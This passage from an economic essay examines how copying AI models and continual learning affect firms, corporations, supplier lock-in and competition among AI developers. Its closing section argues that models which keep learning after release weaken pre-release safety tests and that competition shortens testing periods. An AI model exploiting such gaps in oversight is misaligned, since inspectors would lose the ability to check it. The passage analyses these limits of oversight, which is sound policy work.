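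Mowshowitz also points out that a teacher can send the same AI student into the room, in the same state of mind, as many times as she likes. She could try a hundred versions of the instructions and keep the one that works best, which is impossible with Patel's queue of human saxophone students because each attempt changes the student. A firm could similarly test a new procedure on fresh copies before giving it to all of them, but it would need a reliable measure of success and old cases to replay.

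He also argues that few firms have invested nearly as much in one AI worker as they do in a person. An American doctor goes through college, four years of medical school and years of residency, and many employees in other fields take years to become profitable. Firms invest less in an AI worker partly because next year's model might make the investment worthless. If AI progress slowed, the investment would become more attractive and others could copy the results, which might raise the value of copying for a while.

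### Sutskever's fifteen-year-old

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, instead described a powerful AI as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. It would learn on the job by trial and error. He expected such a system in 5 to 20 years.

In the simple model, $r$ would be very high, and the developer would not need to teach the common part in advance. Patel suggested that copies could learn every job at once and then merge what they had learned, with explosive results. Sutskever, to whom people sometimes attribute this argument, was more cautious. He thought very rapid economic growth was possible but hard to predict, because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds.

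Sutskever also expected companies to specialise. One might use a great deal of computing and experience to become very good at litigation, and a rival might then choose to master something else rather than repeat the effort. Patel objected that a single company could place a copy of its AI in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that things would turn out differently.

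Sutskever's intuition that AI companies will specialise depends on something stopping a company from easily pooling what its copies learn. If its copies can freely share litigation experience, a company has no need to specialise. It may have to if merging what the copies learn damages their skills, if customers forbid it from using their records, or if chips are scarce. Sutskever also doubted the value of making many copies of one researcher, even himself, because a research group benefits from people who think differently.

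### Corporations as slow AIs

Some writers think people have long lived with artificial superhuman agents. The novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in a 2017 talk, and in *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman treats states and corporations as artificial agents that have existed for centuries. A corporation can design an airliner that no single engineer could, outlive its founders and pursue aims that few of its employees share. Some people find the comparison reassuring because laws and competition have kept most corporations in check, while others take it as a warning because these checks have often failed.

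In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts part of the comparison, counting firms, academic communities and countries as collective intelligences. He says they do best on problems that divide into parts people can solve separately. But he reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for a system that vastly outperforms every existing one across many general fields. This definition rules out present-day corporations because they are existing systems, but it doesn't settle whether they are a useful precedent.

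Eliezer Yudkowsky gives more specific reasons for doubt in "Corporations vs. superintelligences". Boeing designs far better aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its best player. Corporations also think no faster than their members, and they can't redesign their members' brains.

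These reasons don't depend on copying, and some apply to copies too. A thousand copies of a mediocre Go player who vote on each move will probably play mediocre Go, for the same reason copies of a model are poor at catching one another's mistakes. Copying changes who does the separate parts. Boeing has a few outstanding engineers and has to put less gifted people in most positions. A firm of copies could put its best engineer in every position, provided the work doesn't require knowledge this engineer lacks. Yudkowsky's earlier essay on corporate evolution and Gwern's on the same subject are more relevant here because they concern what a company can pass on.

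How useful corporations are as a guide to AI therefore depends on $s$ and $r$. If 95% of a job is common and copies learn the rest ten times faster than people, each copy is fully trained in about a day. If only 30% is common and copies learn at a tenth of human speed, training takes three and a half years. In the slow case, rivals, regulators and unions would have about as long to respond as they have had with a fast-growing corporation. In the fast case, chips, customers and the law would cause the main delays, and experience with corporations would be a poor guide to how much time there was to respond.

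Unlike firms, states get much of their power from sources other than expertise. A copied model could contain as much knowledge of tax law as a whole revenue service, but it would have no authority to collect a tax. Copying could still make governments less dependent on skilled officials, who have limited what rulers can do because they take a long time to train and may refuse to cooperate.

For scientific communities, the answer depends on the field. A mathematical proof is valid everywhere and a computer can check it, so both $s$ and $r$ should be high, and the history of scientific communities probably understates how fast mathematical knowledge could spread among copies. That history is a better guide for experimental science, which involves a lot of local knowledge, as the laser builders and Patel's biologist found. Science also relies on people who disagree, and identical copies might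 converge on one view before anyone had tested the others.

Yudkowsky also observes that corporations consist of human beings. Even a ruthless company's staff would object to a plan that killed them and their families. Such refusals are part of what has made corporations tolerable, and replacing the staff with AI copies would remove this safeguard unless the copies refused too. Corporations staffed by humans are therefore a much weaker precedent for one that employs only AIs than their shared legal form suggests.

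### Many small pieces of knowledge

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a related question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might let one project build an AI that improved itself and rapidly overtook everyone else. Hanson thought most useful knowledge consists of many small pieces, which people across the economy discover and improve. He thought no single project could easily gather them all, so he expected AI to raise growth across the economy rather than let one small team get far ahead.

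Hanson was right that capable AI would need an enormous amount of content. Language models learned from trillions of words written by millions of people. But developers could collect all that text in one place and compress it into a single file, which weakens his conclusion. Knowledge can come in many pieces and still be useful everywhere. For example, the boiling points of ten thousand chemicals are all separate facts, but they are the same in every laboratory.

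His argument is stronger when combined with Hayek's. Knowledge that is useful in only one place, or only briefly, gains nothing from copying, and somebody on the spot has to discover it. If most of the value in an economy depends on such knowledge, then $s$ is low and a developer can gain only modestly from copying until $r$ rises well above 1. Nobody knows the share. The success of chains in many industries suggests that much commercial knowledge transfers between places, but the aircraft maker that had to relearn part of its work for a shorter fuselage suggests that some hardly transfers at all.

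Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AI systems could trade knowledge. Hanson expected systems that shared content easily to have an advantage, while Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could use much of one another's content. So far, the answer depends on the form of the knowledge, since notes move between models much more easily than weight changes do.

On whether one project could overtake the rest, Patel wrote in December 2025 that the three leading companies changed places every month or so, with others not far behind. He expected competitors to copy any early form of continual learning too, because using the product would reveal roughly how it worked. This fits Hanson's picture, but Patel was writing when models learned little from their customers.

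### Institutions can employ copies

An insurer doesn't have to choose between being an institution and using AI. It can keep its files, customers and routines and have copies do some of the work. In that case the copies supply the common part and the insurer supplies much of the local part. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, suggest that workers who can add a firm's own context to an AI's work may become especially valuable. (Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when they published, though the company did not support the work.)

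Nobody can copy a worker's tacit knowledge the way they copy a model's, so firms have traditionally had to make it explicit. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of Matsushita, where in 1985 engineers could not get a bread-making machine to knead properly, even after comparing X-rays of the dough. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, spent months as an apprentice to a hotel baker and noticed how he stretched and twisted the dough. She and the engineers needed another year to build that motion into the machine. Every machine they sold could then reproduce it, so in the simple model they had moved a piece of one baker's skill into the common part.

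Copying may also change how firms are organised. Economists who study hierarchies point out that experts have little time, so firms have other staff handle routine problems and pass on only the difficult ones. If an AI model has learned some of an expert's judgment, copies of the model can apply that judgment to every case. The expert can then concentrate on new problems, which are also the ones the next version of the model needs to learn from.

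Firms can change $s$ and $r$. Intel raised $s$ by making its plants identical, and a chain raises it by giving every branch the same till. A firm raises $r$ by recording the reasons for decisions that people used to explain only in conversation. Such changes cost money, and some would destroy local adaptations that customers value. But a firm has more reason to make these changes once it has thousands of AI workers, so copies may eventually do better than the current values of $s$ and $r$ suggest.

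Patel and Amodei disagree about how quickly firms will adopt copies of AI models. Patel thinks copies should be easier to bring in than people, because an employer can't be sure whether a job applicant is any good but can start another copy of a model that has already proved itself. He argues that firms would adopt models at once if the models were as capable as skilled people, so slow adoption must mean that they lack something important. Amodei replies that large companies adopt even very useful tools more slowly than start-ups do, because lawyers and security staff have to approve them and managers have to plan how thousands of employees will use them. Since either explanation could account for slow adoption, it is weak evidence about $r$.

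### Switching to another supplier

A model that learns a customer's business becomes harder to replace. Patel observes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a programmer can now start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. Once models improve by working for a customer, AI companies will be able to charge much more for them. He expects these companies to offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

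The simple model gives a rough measure of this lock-in. A new supplier's copy already has the common skills, so replacing the old one costs

$$\frac{(1-s)L}{r}$$

months of learning at each workplace. With $s = 0.7$ and $L = 6$, that is 1.8 months at $r = 1$ and 18 months at $r = 0.1$. Lock-in is therefore strongest when models learn slowly but keep what they learn. A rival model that learned very quickly could catch up in days, especially if the customer had kept good records of past work. Firms that want to be able to switch should make sure they own those records, along with any notes the copies write.

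An employee who knows a firm's secrets can also leave, but she takes only her own knowledge, and the firm can try to persuade her to stay. An AI supplier may hold what thousands of copies have learned about a firm while also working for its competitors. Lambert worries about the incentives this creates. He wrote in his newsletter that he would rather companies did not offer the public continual learning on the current path, because a company with a fast, personal feedback loop could use it much as social media companies have used theirs.

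Lock-in also affects whether one developer could pull ahead. In December 2025 Patel doubted that the first company to make progress on continual learning would dominate the market. By August 2026 he expected the advantage of being ahead to grow, since the best model would attract the most demanding work and learn most from it. The two views are compatible if rivals can copy the leader's learning method but not the experience it has already gained from customers. The leader's advantage would then be largest in common skills, which it can use everywhere, and smallest in knowledge that only one customer needs.

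### Tests before release

Learning on the job would also weaken safety tests that developers run before release. Patel thinks it unwise to lock in rules that treat release as the decisive moment, and suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, a quarterly inspection would examine one of more than 400 versions. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 conference talk, adds that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single model that doesn't change.

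Competition could also shorten the testing period. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it publicly in June. If models learned mainly from customers, a delay like that would mean four months of lost experience, and a rival with a worse model could use the time to catch up. Once each customer has its own weights, inspectors will also have to decide how many of the thousands of versions to examine and how to find the ones that have changed most.
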